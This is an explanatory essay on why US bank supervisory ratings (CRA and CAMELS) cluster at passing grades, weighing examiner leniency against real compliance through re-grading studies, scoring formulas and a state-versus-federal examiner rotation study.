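# Why supervisory ratings drift toward universal passing grades and what AI audits should learn

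## What a supervisory rating is and what a pass can tell you

A supervisory rating is a grade that an official examiner gives a regulated firm after an examination. Regulators use these grades where customers and neighbors cannot easily check a firm, and banking is the oldest large example in the United States. A passing grade is any grade that triggers no restrictions on the firm. Most scales have four or five steps, but the boundary between the lowest pass and the highest fail usually matters far more to the firm than the others.

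When American examiners grade banks on lending to their communities, almost every bank passes. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether the banks are lending well or the examiners are grading leniently.

### Two bank ratings

Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 (CRA), federal regulators assess how well each bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, including low- and moderate-income neighborhoods. The U.S. Code's *Written evaluations* section requires the regulator to report each examination in a public and a confidential section and to give one of four grades. Outstanding and Satisfactory are passes, while Needs to Improve and Substantial Noncompliance are not. Regulators have had to disclose the grades since July 1990, but they may keep statements they judge "too sensitive or speculative in nature" in the confidential section. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evaluating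 a Bank's CRA Performance*, large banks also receive separate grades for lending, investment and service. Those grades divide Satisfactory into high and low, but the overall grade does not, so a bank that barely passed and one that nearly earned an Outstanding receive the same public grade.

The other rating, CAMELS, concerns whether a bank is financially safe. The name is an acronym for the six things examiners grade: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank an overall grade, called the composite rating, on the same scale. More than 8,500 institutions receive these grades, according to *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Regulators share a bank's grades with its directors and senior managers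 but not with the public.

The pass line runs between 2 and 3. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the federal bank regulators set common standards, wrote the definitions in the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996). A bank with a composite 2 is "fundamentally sound", with moderate weaknesses that its managers can and will correct. A 3 means "some degree of supervisory concern", although failure still appears unlikely. At 4 failure is a distinct possibility, and at 5 it is highly probable. (In May 2026 the FFIEC (2026) proposed narrowing the grounds for a 3 or worse.)

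A fail on either rating mostly hurts a bank that wants to grow. Under the U.S. Code, regulators must consider a bank's CRA record when the bank applies to open a branch, merge or buy another bank. A banking group also cannot become a financial holding company, the legal form that allows a wider range of financial business, unless every bank it owns is rated at least Satisfactory, with an allowance for recent acquisitions. Under CAMELS, a bank needs a 2 or better on both the composite and the management component to count as "well managed", and its parent group needs that status to use its full powers to expand into financial activities, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). A 3 can also bring higher deposit insurance charges and enforcement action.

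Outsiders seldom see these consequences take effect. In a letter to its regional banks, the Federal Reserve (2014) said it expects a bank with a less-than-satisfactory grade to fix the underlying problems before it asks to expand. It makes some exceptions, such as for a new branch that would fill an unmet need in a poorer area. When its staff intend to recommend a refusal, they usually warn the bank, and the bank usually withdraws its application. Between 2009 and 2012, banks made roughly 7,000 filings and withdrew about 700 of them. More than a third of those withdrawals involved problems serious enough for staff to recommend denial. A count of formal refusals would therefore badly understate the consequences of a failing grade.

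### How an examination becomes a grade

Both ratings start from written standards that consist largely of adjectives. In a table of the CRA criteria from the Atlanta Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, a large bank whose response to local credit needs is "good or adequate" belongs in the Satisfactory column, and one whose response is "poor" belongs in Needs to Improve. The share of loans that it makes inside its own area should be "high or adequate" and not "small". The table contains no number that separates adequate from poor. A bank also doesn't have to match the whole column. Under the OCC's *Community Reinvestment Act Regulations*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's version of the rule for national banks, exceptionally strong performance in some respects may make up for weak performance in others.

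CAMELS leaves just as much to the examiner. Examiners decide how much weight to give each of the six components at a particular bank, rather than averaging them to get the composite. When some commenters objected in 1996 that the factors were subjective, the FFIEC replied that subjectivity and judgment "cannot be eliminated" but that experienced examiners could apply them reasonably. It also kept comparisons with similar banks out of the rating definitions, because it did not want examiners to rely too heavily on statistics to justify a grade. There is a decent case for this discretion, since a small rural lender and a global bank need very different controls, and a formula that suited one would not suit the other. But it also means that nobody can recompute a grade from the published standard and show that it was wrong.

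Examiners gather the evidence for a rating during a visit that they plan around risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, describes the procedure in its manual *Risk-Focused, Forward-Looking Safety and Soundness Supervision* (2021). The examiner in charge first studies the bank's business, financial reports and earlier examinations, then writes a plan that assigns more hours to risky areas and only baseline procedures to the rest. During the examination, the team tests transactions to see whether staff follow the bank's policies and whether management's reports are accurate. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means that past grades help decide how closely the next team looks, so a mistaken pass may become harder to discover. Past grades affect CRA examinations more directly, since a bank with assets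 of $250 million or less and an Outstanding grade faces a routine examination at most once every 60 months.

Before the visit ends, the examiner discusses the proposed grades with supervisors and then with the bank's senior managers, who can respond. After these discussions, a reviewer at the FDIC checks that the evidence supports the grades and that the grades fit the definitions. CRA grades are also provisional until the FDIC completes its internal review.

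The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC's Controls Over the CAMELS Rating Review Process* (2008) examined how much difference that review makes. A supervisor in the local field office generally signed reports on banks graded 1 or 2, while reports on banks graded 3 or worse went to the regional office. Examiners considering a 3, 4 or 5 also consulted extensively with colleagues first. Officials said proposed grades were rarely changed, and several reviewers could recall only two or three changes in a year. The auditors could not check this, because none of the six regions kept a central record of changes, and no rule required examiners and reviewers to write down why they had agreed on a new grade. The FDIC promised to start tracking unresolved disagreements. The audit is old, and practice may well have changed since. But even a firm count of changes would have been hard to interpret,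 because reviewers might rarely alter grades either because the examiners' work is excellent or because they approve it with little scrutiny.

A bank that dislikes its final grade can appeal. Since 1994, federal law has required every bank regulator to offer an appeal to an official who does not report to whoever made the decision. Under the FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, a panel of three hears the case. At least one member must have examined or supervised banks, and at least one must have worked in the industry. The bank bears the burden of proof. The office that runs these panels opened on August 4, 2026, according to Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026), and it reaches its own decision "without deferring to the judgments of either party".

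Banks have made little use of such procedures. The MReport, a trade publication, reported in about 2012 that the FDIC had received 41 requests for review in five years and sustained only one. By comparison, the Inspector General's auditors counted 7,831 safety examinations in 2006 and 2007 alone. Appeals therefore do little to correct grades that are too harsh and nothing to correct those that are too generous, because only the bank can appeal. A community group that considers a Satisfactory undeserved cannot take the case to the panel.

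### One pass rate, two explanations

Suppose a regulator announces that 97% of firms passed. One explanation is that the firms comply. They know the standard and that an examiner is coming, and a fail would hurt them badly, so they fix their problems in advance. A high pass rate is then what successful regulation should produce. The other explanation is leniency, where examiners give false passes, meaning passing grades for firms that do not meet the standard. A mixture of the two is likelier than either extreme, but the proportions matter a great deal to anyone relying on a pass.

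Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms (20%) are deficient. Examiners fail 30 of the deficient firms (15%) and mistakenly fail 4 of the 800 sound ones (0.5%). In total, 34 firms fail (3.4%) and 966 pass, including 170 that are deficient. Before the examination, the chance that any given firm was deficient was 20%. If the firm passes, the chance falls to 170/966, or 17.6%, so a pass lowers the estimate by 2.4 percentage points.

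In general, let *q* be the share of firms that are deficient, *d* the share of deficient firms that examiners fail, and *s* the share of sound firms that they fail. Bayes' rule then gives

P(deficient | pass) = *q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)]

which here is 0.170 / (0.170 + 0.796) = 0.176. If examiners failed sound and deficient firms at the same rate, so that *d* = *s*, the result would equal *q* and a pass would carry no information at all. A fail is another matter. In the example 30 of the 34 failing firms, or 88%, really are deficient. Lenient examiners can be quite trustworthy when they do fail someone.

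Now compare a second invented industry, with far better firms and far stricter examiners:

| | Lenient examiners | Strict examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that are deficient | 20% | 3.2% |
| Deficient firms that fail | 15% | 90% |
| Sound firms that fail | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **All firms that fail** | **3.4%** | **3.4%** |
| Deficient firms among those that pass | 17.6% | 0.3% |

The published pass rate is 96.6% in both industries, but among firms that passed, about one in six is deficient in the first industry and about one in 300 in the second. The overall failure rate is *qd* + (1 − *q*)*s*, which depends on three unknowns, so we can't work out each of them from that rate alone, however precisely we measure it.

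The example makes an important simplification by treating "deficient" as a plain fact about a firm. When a standard uses words like "adequate", two honest people can disagree about where deficiency begins, so some of what a critic calls leniency may be disagreement about the standard itself.

### Telling compliance from leniency

The easiest test is to grade the same file again. A second person reads the evidence that the examiner collected, without seeing the original grade, and assigns a new one. If the new grades are consistently lower, that points to rating inflation, meaning grades higher than the evidence in the examiner's own file supports. An agency's internal review could double as this test if reviewers worked blind and someone recorded every change in grade. But re-grading cannot detect problems the examiner never looked for, because a thin file that records no problems will still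 support a pass on a second reading.

Sending a second rater to the firm avoids that problem. This rater works independently of the first examiner and gathers fresh evidence, preferably soon afterwards and without warning, so that the two results can be compared. If the second rater is accurate, the comparison gives direct estimates of *q* and *d*. But a second examination costs much more, and two examiners with the same training and employer may be equally lenient, in which case they could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

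Grades can be checked against later outcomes without relying on anyone's opinion of the file. If grades mean something, firms that passed should get into serious trouble less often than firms that did not. CAMELS ratings do fairly well on this test. The FFIEC cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025) that found supervisory ratings more informative about bank failure than balance sheet figures alone. This is evidence that examiners learn things about banks that the accounts do not show.

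Ratings can predict failure and still be lenient, because predicting failure depends mainly on putting banks in the right order. If examiners graded every bank one step too kindly, the weaker banks would still have the worse grades, but many that belonged at 3 would get a 2 and face no restriction. The grade also changes the outcome. The FFIEC cites other studies in which banks expanded their lending more slowly after a downgrade, and a bank that pulls back in time may never suffer the failure that would have confirmed the examiner's judgment. CRA ratings are even harder to test, because no single later event shows that a bank neglected its community in the way that insolvency shows a bank was unsafe.

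Where such tests do point to leniency, they leave open why it arose. There are five main candidates, and more than one may be at work in the same system:

- Examiners may have more to lose from giving a failing grade than from giving a passing one.
- Regulatory capture may have set in, so that the regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public.
- The scale may be so coarse that firms of very different quality share one passing grade.
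- The rated firm may choose and pay its own rater.
- Legislators or regulators may rewrite the rules after too many firms fail.

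## Community Reinvestment Act ratings: how almost every bank came to pass

CRA grades provide a long public record for testing these explanations. Regulators have published each bank's grade since 1990, and industry totals go back to the early 1980s. About 98% of banks passed in most of those years, but for a few years around 1990, one in ten failed.

Congress passed the CRA in 1977 to counter redlining, in which banks refused loans across whole neighborhoods, usually poor or mostly minority ones, even to creditworthy borrowers. The original law was two pages long, according to *Banking on a Curve* (Conti-Brown and Feinstein, 2023), a history and statistical study by two Wharton School professors. It left regulators to decide what counted as a good record of local lending. The regulators had not wanted the job. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress that his agency already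 encouraged such lending and needed no new law, and the head of the FDIC warned of needless paperwork.

For the first ten years of the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA), regulators looked mainly at banks' procedures and paid less attention to where the loans went. Banks applied to expand about 40,000 times in that decade, and regulators refused eight applications on CRA grounds. They first blocked a merger for a poor CRA record in 1989.

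### The years when one bank in ten failed

The early totals come from Thomas (2000), in *CRA Grade Inflation*, a study by a finance lecturer who had followed the ratings for a decade. Between 1982 and 1987, examiners gave a below-satisfactory grade to between 1.6% and 2.6% of banks. Senator William Proxmire, who wrote the act, told a hearing that regulators seemed to think everyone lived in Lake Wobegon, the fictional radio town where all the children are above average. "Almost all get high ratings year after year," he complained, and he asked how so many neighborhoods could go on failing while so many lenders went on passing. (Thomas dates the hearing to 1988, Conti-Brown and Feinstein to 1989.)

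The share of low grades then rose to 3.8% in 1988, 10.3% in 1989 and more than 11% in both 1990 and 1991. In 1989, as part of its rescue of the savings and loan industry, Congress ordered regulators to publish the grades and replaced a five-number scale with the four verbal grades still in use. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings institutions until 2011, was the harshest grader, and almost a quarter of its grades in 1990 were fails.

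The fivefold rise in the share of banks failing over two years probably came from a change in grading rather than an equal rise in banks neglecting their communities. Either examiners had been passing such banks all along, or they now applied a stricter standard. Either way, the 98% pass rate of the mid-1980s had depended heavily on how examiners chose to grade.

Thomas connects the increase in low grades to publication, and the timing fits, since the increase began when disclosure became likely and continued as it approached. But examiners had also just been scolded in Congress, and the average CRA examination grew from seven hours to thirty between 1989 and 1991. Examiners should find more problems in longer visits, whether or not the ratings are published.

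Even in these strict years, some passes looked odd. Thomas reviewed 250 of the best and worst public evaluations and found a small Texas bank rated Outstanding whose loans came to 11% of its deposits, when 65% was normal for similar banks. In 1992, Senate staff read about 284 evaluations and found that examiners had counted a $60,000 credit line for Girl Scout cookies in a bank's favor. The regulators had chosen which evaluations to send, so they could have picked better ones.

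The stricter grading did not last. In 1993 President Clinton asked regulators for clearer and more objective rules, and in 1995 they issued rules that judged banks on their actual lending, with separate tests for small and large banks. The share of low grades then fell below 2%, about where it had been before Proxmire complained, even though harder numbers might have made a failing grade easier to defend.

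### Thirty-one years of published grades

Conti-Brown and Feinstein analyzed 78,642 examinations from 1990 to 2021 in the regulators' shared database. Examiners gave a rating of Outstanding in 14% of them, Satisfactory in 82%, Needs to Improve in 3%, and Substantial Noncompliance, the lowest grade, in less than 0.5%. The last two are failing grades, and together they account for 3.55% of the examinations, or roughly 2,800 in three decades.

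No agency failed many institutions. The OTS failed 8.1%, the FDIC 3.5%, the OCC 1.8% and the Federal Reserve 1.4%. These averages exaggerate the differences between agencies because they cover different years. The Federal Reserve's data begin in 1995, after the strictest period, while the OTS's data include that period and stop in 2011, before the most lenient years. Every agency was harshest in its first few years on record, and only the OTS became stricter again, in the late 2000s. Conti-Brown and Feinstein offer two explanations for this, which they regard as guesses. Thrifts under financial stress may have dropped their community lending, or the OTS may have been trying to look tougher to a Congress that was considering abolishing it.

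By one estimate, the share of low grades across all the agencies fell from 7.6% in the mid-1990s to 0.5% in the first half of 2021. The 7.6% figure looks somewhat high, since other counts from the time have about 98% of banks passing by 1996. It may reflect the years just before the new rules, or smoothing in the trend line. In either case, the share clearly fell at every agency.

They compared these results with 21,514 credit ratings that Standard & Poor's gave American banks over the same period, to show that banks can be graded differently. Standard & Poor's rated 9.5% of banks below investment grade, meaning it considered their ability to repay doubtful. It gave 47% of banks its middle grade, while 82% received the middle CRA grade.

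This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two ratings serve different purposes. Investors use credit ratings to choose among borrowers, so a rating that hardly varied would be worthless to them. Regulators use a CRA grade mostly to check whether a bank has met a minimum standard, and it isn't strange for most firms to meet a minimum. Conti-Brown and Feinstein partly answer this objection by pointing out that banks are also heavily regulated to keep them financially sound, yet Standard & Poor's still marks down almost one in ten.

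They distrust the grades mainly because of the condition of the neighborhoods. About 3.7 million Americans live in areas with no bank branch within ten miles, and in the mid-2010s a majority of African Americans either had no bank account or had recently used a payday lender or similar business. The two authors ask how this can be true if nearly every bank serves its community well. They acknowledge that things might have been worse without the act.

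Examiners could still be grading honestly under those conditions, because the law leaves so much out. A bank draws the boundary of the community on which examiners assess it, normally around its own branches and deposit-taking machines. It can serve that area well and do nothing for a poor district outside it. Credit unions and lenders that take no deposits face no CRA examination, and by 2019 the two largest mortgage lenders in the country took no deposits. So conditions in the neighborhoods may show that the standard is weak or narrow, without showing that examiners misapply it.

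Examiners still give a few banks low grades. In 2022 regulators proposed the overhaul that became the 2023 CRA rule, but banks still receive the same four grades, and the FDIC still publishes them monthly. Its lists for eight consecutive months, from Orrick's *FDIC releases July 2025 CRA evaluations* (2025) to Orrick's *FDIC releases list of banks evaluated for CRA compliance* (2026), cover 440 banks. Examiners rated 29 of them Outstanding, 400 Satisfactory and 11 Needs to Improve, a failure rate of 2.5%. RegReport's *Three banks ‘outstanding,’ three others ‘need improvement’* (2025) reports that three of 58 banks failed in September 2025. Its *Dearth of banks earning ‘outstanding’ CRA ratings* (2026) reports that two failed the next month and none were rated Outstanding. Eleven failures are too few to establish a trend, though the 2021 rate would have produced only about two.

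The OCC currently gives Outstanding ratings five times as often as the FDIC, though the two agencies' pass rates are nearly equal. In the OCC's lists for four months, published between August 2025 and August 2026, 25 of 74 banks (34%) were Outstanding and one failed. The failing bank appears in Orrick's *OCC releases CRA evaluations for July* (2026). The other three lists are in Orrick's *FDIC and OCC release CRA evaluations for May and July of 2025* (2025), *OCC releases CRA evaluations for February 2026* (2026) and *OCC releases CRA evaluations for April* (2026). National banks may be better at community reinvestment than the mostly smaller banks the FDIC supervises, but the difference at least raises the question of whether the two agencies mean the same thing by Outstanding.

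### Re-grading 1,407 examinations

Thomas tried to measure how much of this is leniency by regrading the examinations, since pass rates alone can't settle the question. He used all 1,407 small-bank evaluations that regulators published in the first nine months of 1996, just after the new rules took effect. Small banks were those with less than $250 million in assets and no large parent company. They made up 81% of all banks but held only 14% of the industry's assets.

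The new small-bank examination suited his purpose, because each of its four main tests rested largely on a ratio that an outsider could recalculate. Examiners marked a bank on each test as exceeding, meeting or not meeting the standard. Thomas chose a benchmark for each ratio and marked the bank again:

| What the test measured | Thomas's benchmark | Marks he judged inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Loans as a share of deposits | The median for comparable banks | 36.8% |
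| Share of loans made inside the bank's own area | 50% to meet the standard, 85% to exceed it | 7.4% |
| Share of loans to lower-income people, or to small firms and farms | The share of such families, firms or farms in the area | 52.0% |
| Share of loans in lower-income neighborhoods | The share of the area's neighborhoods that are lower-income | 36.0% |

Three people read each file in turn. The first analyst calculated the ratios, looked up the benchmarks and judged every mark and the overall grade. A senior analyst checked the calculations and made a separate judgment, which replaced the first where they differed. Thomas then reviewed the file and made the final judgment. When a file lacked information, they consulted outside data or called the bank, so the study drew on somewhat more than what the examiner had written.

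Thomas concluded that 47.1% of the overall grades were too high. He considered 31.6% clearly one step too high and 0.5% two steps too high. For the other 15.0%, he thought inflation was likely but lacked the information to be sure. Inflation was most common among Outstanding grades, at 89%. About a third of Satisfactory grades were inflated, which matters more because most of those banks should have failed.

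Examiners failed 34 of the 1,407 banks, or 2.4%. Thomas's preferred estimate, which counts half of the "likely" cases as real, is that about 21% deserved to fail. If he was right, examiners caught only about one in nine deficient banks, and about 19% of the banks that passed should have failed.

Some of his examples are clear-cut. Examiners called a Texas bank's loan-to-deposit ratio reasonable and comparable to its competitors' without reporting the figure, which was 38%. The three local competitors had ratios of 56%, 58% and 76%. Examiners rated two banks, one in Missouri and one in Minnesota, as exceeding the standard for lending in lower-income neighborhoods, although neither had made any loans there. They judged another Minnesota bank's lending to poorer borrowers from eight consumer loans, each below $1,000.

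The share of inflated grades again differed by agency. Thomas judged 52.0% of grades inflated at the FDIC, 50.9% at the Federal Reserve, 45.3% at the OCC and 29.7% at the OTS. The gap was even wider between offices within the Federal Reserve, where he counted 21 inflated grades out of 23 at the Minneapolis bank and 7 out of 26 at the Chicago bank. Both offices were applying the same rules, though the samples are small and the local banks they graded may have differed.

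Thomas explains the pattern with what he calls the friendly regulator hypothesis. An examiner who proposes a low grade has to defend it face to face with the bank's managers. The bank may then complain to the examiner's superiors or appeal, which draws unwelcome attention from the regional office and sometimes from Washington. Giving a Satisfactory avoids all of this, and examiners get no credit for a deserved failing grade. Thomas also mentions critics who point to examiners hoping for a later job in the industry. Examiners therefore have much more reason to round a borderline grade up than down, and they can do so without being corrupt or consciously deciding to be lenient.

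This is plausible, but the re-grading can only show that grades are too high, not why. Thomas tried to find the reason with regressions. The lending ratios explained between 6% and 45% of the variation in examiners' marks on the individual tests, and all four ratios together explained 21% of the variation in overall grades. He attributed much of the remaining variation to friendliness.

That step is unsound because his regressions used the raw ratios without comparing each to its local benchmark. He himself notes that a 60% loan-to-deposit ratio might exceed the standard for a small Texas bank but fall short of it for a California thrift. Even a perfectly strict examiner who adjusted for local benchmarks would give grades that the raw ratios predict poorly.

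### How far to trust the re-grading

The 47% figure has weaknesses too. Thomas's readers could see the examiner's grade and the judgments of earlier readers, and Thomas, who had the final say, had already concluded in print that CRA grades were inflated. In that earlier work he estimated that 1992 grades, properly adjusted, would have been 6% Outstanding, 72% Satisfactory, 20% Needs to Improve and 2% Substantial Noncompliance. For 1996 he arrived at 6%, 73%, 20% and 1%. Thomas took the similarity as a sign that the new rules had changed little, but it could equally mean that he applied the same personal standard both times.

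The benchmarks are also his own. Lower-income families may make up a third of an area but a smaller share of the people who want a mortgage and can afford one, so a bank could miss that benchmark without neglecting anyone. Under the rules, examiners must also consider each bank's circumstances, such as local competition, its finances and the state of the economy. Thomas agrees that this part is subjective and tried to take it into account, but an examiner who had spent days at the bank would often know more about those circumstances than someone reading the public report.

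The table above shows that Thomas found the least inflation, 7.4%, on the one test with fixed numerical cutoffs, and the most on the test he considered hardest to assess. This pattern fits both readings of his results. Examiners may have been lenient wherever the rules gave them room, or they and Thomas may simply have disagreed more on tests that left more room for disagreement.

Stegman, Cochran and Faris (2001), in *Creating a Scorecard for the CRA Service Test*, found what may be a mistake in Thomas's earlier work on large banks. Thomas had criticized examiners for counting free checking accounts as community development services, but regulators' own guidance allowed low-cost accounts to count. A reviewer who regrades banks and misreads the rules will find grade inflation that isn't there.

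The study is still useful evidence of inflation. Thomas presumed that the examiner's overall grade was correct unless the evidence clearly outweighed it. If he and the examiners had disagreed only at random, the errors would have run in both directions, but he found 663 grades that were too high and only a handful that were too low. Either examiners were systematically generous or Thomas was systematically strict, and probably both. If half of the passes he judged false reflected only his own strictness, about 12% of banks should still have failed, five times as many as did. The exact share of inflated grades is unknown, but it seems unlikely that it was close to zero.

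### How the scoring leads to Satisfactory

The scoring rules would produce many Satisfactory grades even if examiners had no wish to please anybody. Small banks start with a presumption in their favor, which Thomas describes as the OCC's "satisfactory until proven otherwise" approach. He followed the same approach when examiners had not analyzed a bank's lending by neighborhood, and assumed that it met the standard. The small-bank examination had no explicit formula for combining the marks on its four tests, and nine banks in his sample received a Satisfactory despite failing two of them.

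Large banks did have a formula. Examiners converted the separate grades for lending, investment and service into points:

| Grade on the component | Lending | Investment | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| High Satisfactory | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Low Satisfactory | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Needs to Improve | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Substantial Noncompliance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A total of 20 or more points earned an Outstanding, and 11 to 19 a Satisfactory, provided the bank had at least a Low Satisfactory for lending. A bank with Low Satisfactory on every test had 12 points and one with High Satisfactory on every test had 17, so both received an overall Satisfactory.

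The formula also lets a strong grade on one component offset a failing grade on another. Stegman and colleagues, at the University of North Carolina, collected the component grades from 1,954 large-bank examinations between 1996 and early 2001. Examiners failed 17.5% of banks on investment, about 1% on lending and 0.7% on service, but only 1.6% overall. So examiners in these years were willing to fail banks quite often, at least on a component where failing seldom decided the overall result.

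A sensible argument for letting components offset one another is that a bank that lends generously may have few good local investments to make. But offsetting also puts a lot of pressure on how the last few points are awarded. A bank with a Low Satisfactory for lending (6 points) and a Needs to Improve for investment (1 point) needs 4 more points to pass, which means at least a High Satisfactory for service.

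Stegman and colleagues found that banks with 7 points from lending and investment had unusually good service grades. Banks that did well on lending and investment generally did well on service too, so these banks would be expected to have poor service grades. After controlling for size, region and regulator, banks with 9 points, which needed only a Low Satisfactory on service to pass, had about a fifth of the 7-point banks' odds of a higher service grade. The pattern held at all four agencies. Service grades jumped similarly at 15 points, where a top service grade lifts a bank to an overall Outstanding.

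Examiners may have inflated service grades for banks they didn't want to fail. Or the banks, knowing their investments were weak, may have worked harder on services. Stegman and colleagues read a sample of the files and found signs of both. First National Bank of Central California had two-thirds of its branches in lower-income areas and had provided 1,600 hours of community services, so its High Satisfactory looks earned. Midwest Savings Bank of Ohio got the same grade, and passed because of it, even though neither of its two branches was in a lower-income area and its examiners could identify no community services. Many other files fell in between. The researchers leaned toward inflation as the more powerful explanation, and the Midwest case is hard to explain any other way, but the statistics alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

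Whatever the cause, the grade provides little information about most banks. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), an association that campaigns for more lending in poorer areas, has asked regulators to split Satisfactory into high and low in the overall grade as well. NCRC's *Do CRA Ratings Reflect Differences in Performance* reports that the OCC hesitated because the statute lists only four grades. The paper suggests publishing a score out of 100 alongside the grade, which would avoid that problem. Conti-Brown and Feinstein would go further and grade banks on a curve.

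### The FDIC stops giving out Outstandings

In 1998 the FDIC rated nearly a quarter of its banks Outstanding, a larger share than any other agency. By 2002 the figure had fallen to 3.8%, the smallest share of the four agencies, according to American Banker's *FDIC Gets Stingy with 'Outstanding' CRA Grade*. The FDIC declined to discuss the change. If grades simply followed banks' performance, an agency's distribution should change more slowly than this.

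A 1999 change in the law may account for some of it. The change set a five-year gap between examinations for small banks rated Outstanding and a four-year gap for those rated Satisfactory. A small bank rated Outstanding in 1998 would therefore not normally have been due again until 2003, which removed many of the best performers from the 2002 group. The number of examinations at all agencies fell by about 30% between 1999 and 2002. This would have affected the FDIC most because it supervised many small banks.

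But the same law applied to the other agencies, and the OCC's share of Outstanding grades was rising. When the banks from 1998 began to come due for examination in 2003, the FDIC's share recovered only to 6% in the results available at the time. In the eight months to February 2026, it was 6.6%. The most likely explanation is that somebody at the FDIC decided, openly or not, that Outstanding should be rare, and examiners complied. If so, an agency can change its grades a great deal within a few years without a new statute or a comparable change in the banks.

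The FDIC's stricter grading changed the top of the scale. The agency gave a failing grade to only 1.5% of its banks in 2002, and most banks that would once have been Outstanding were now Satisfactory, so hardly any were worse off. Some banks had wanted the change. Robert Gnaizda of the Greenlining Institute, a community advocacy group, told the newspaper that the best banks had been complaining, because an Outstanding meant little "when the bad bank down the street got the same rating". Others were happy with a Satisfactory, since losing an Outstanding later could attract protests against a merger. Thomas describes an Illinois thrift that persuaded its examiner to give it the lower grade. He told American Banker that the FDIC was being strict in the wrong place, because a bank can get by with a B but not with a D or an F.

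### The banks' reply

Bankers have always said that they pass because they do what the law asks. A failing grade can stop a merger, so they hire staff to manage CRA compliance, study the criteria and make the loans. Even some of their critics partly agree. After NCRC found that all but one of the 50 largest banks had passed their latest examination, its chief executive, Jesse Van Tol, said the banks had "figured out how to fulfill their CRA obligations". NCRC concluded that the rules needed to be tighter. Thomas mentions a less flattering explanation, that banks have learned how to pass the examination whatever their lending is like.

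There is good evidence that the act changes what banks do. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, cited by NCRC's researchers, found that the CRA raised home lending in lower-income neighborhoods by up to 20%. If the law pushes banks to lend more, some of the high pass rate must be real compliance. But fear of an examination can lead banks to lend more even when examiners pass many that fall short.

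The grades themselves partly track lending. NCRC's researchers used a Federal Reserve database of 6,300 examinations from 2005 to 2017 and compared banks' grades on the lending component with the share of their home loans that went to lower-income borrowers. They took the median across the local areas in which examiners had assessed each group of banks:

| Grade for lending | Median share of home loans to lower-income borrowers |
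|---|---|
| Outstanding | 11.83% |
| High Satisfactory | 12.78% |
| Low Satisfactory | 10.43% |
| Needs to Improve | 2.13% |

On this measure, the three passing grades barely differ, and the top two are in the wrong order. The measure is only one part of the lending grade, and a bank can make up for a weak result elsewhere. The grades differed much more on community development loans, which are larger loans for projects such as apartment buildings. Among banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets, the median ratio of these loans to deposits was 3.97% for banks graded Outstanding, 1.63% for High Satisfactory and 0.41% for Low Satisfactory. NCRC's researchers concluded that the system needed sharpening but was neither broken nor arbitrary, which seems fair.

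The big drop in the table is at the pass line. The share of home loans going to lower-income borrowers was about a fifth as large at banks that failed as at banks that barely passed. This supports the banks in one respect, because it means that examiners who gave a failing grade usually had a good reason. But if examiners had failed every bank below a cutoff somewhere between 2% and 10%, we would expect many failing banks just under the cutoff, and a median closer to that of the banks that barely passed. The gap suggests that examiners reserved failing grades for banks that made almost no such loans and passed nearly all the others.

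## State and federal examiners at the same banks: a test of regulatory capture

Thomas's re-grading suggested that CRA grades were too high but could not show why. People often suspect regulatory capture in such cases. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often ends up serving the industry it is meant to control. But the term has several meanings, and a remedy for one kind of capture may do nothing about the others.

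In the crudest form of regulatory capture, examiners go easy on a bank in return for a bribe or, more plausibly, in the hope of a job there later. Critics call the movement of staff between regulators and industry the revolving door. Capture can also come from dependence, since examiners get much of their information from a bank's own managers, and some agencies are funded by fees from banks. Or a regulator may spare a weak bank out of sympathy for the local economy, because a harsh grade could reduce jobs and lending in the area. It's debatable whether such sympathy is capture, since local workers and borrowers are part of the public. But it leads to the same false passes, and if the bank then fails, a national deposit insurance fund bears much of the loss.

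Thomas's own explanation, the friendly regulator hypothesis, requires none of this. An examiner only has to dislike arguing with a bank's managers.

### Taking turns at the same bank

Differences in agencies' average grades are hard to interpret because banks can choose their regulator, so the agencies end up with different kinds of banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found a way around this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014).

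A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC otherwise. Congress passed the Riegle Act in 1994 to reduce the burden of double examinations, and the two supervisors began taking turns at most of these banks. They alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. Both give CAMELS grades, where a lower number is better.

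Since the schedule is fixed in advance, a federal turn is no more likely than a state turn to fall in a bad year for the bank. In early 1996, about 2,200 banks were in a federal turn and 2,500 in a state turn, and their average grades were almost identical (1.54 and 1.55). If federal examiners give worse grades than state examiners at the same banks over many years, the difference should come from the examiners.

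The study covers 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. It excludes banks that received a 3 or worse at their last examination, because such banks leave the rotation. It therefore mostly tests how willing each supervisor is to lower a passing grade, and provides little evidence about banks already in trouble. Economists still use the method. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used the rotation to measure the effects of supervision, according to slides from a 2026 conference discussion at Columbia SIPA, Columbia University's public affairs school.

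Federal examiners gave grades that were 0.095 points worse on average. That is roughly what we would see if one bank in ten received a grade one step worse from the federal examiner and the other nine received the same grade from both. The gap was widest for the management component (0.119), which leaves the most to judgment, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057). It also shows up in a simple count of the times a grade changed:

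| Change in the composite grade | Number | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 2,951 | 45% | 55% |
| Downgrades | 5,946 | 62% | 38% |
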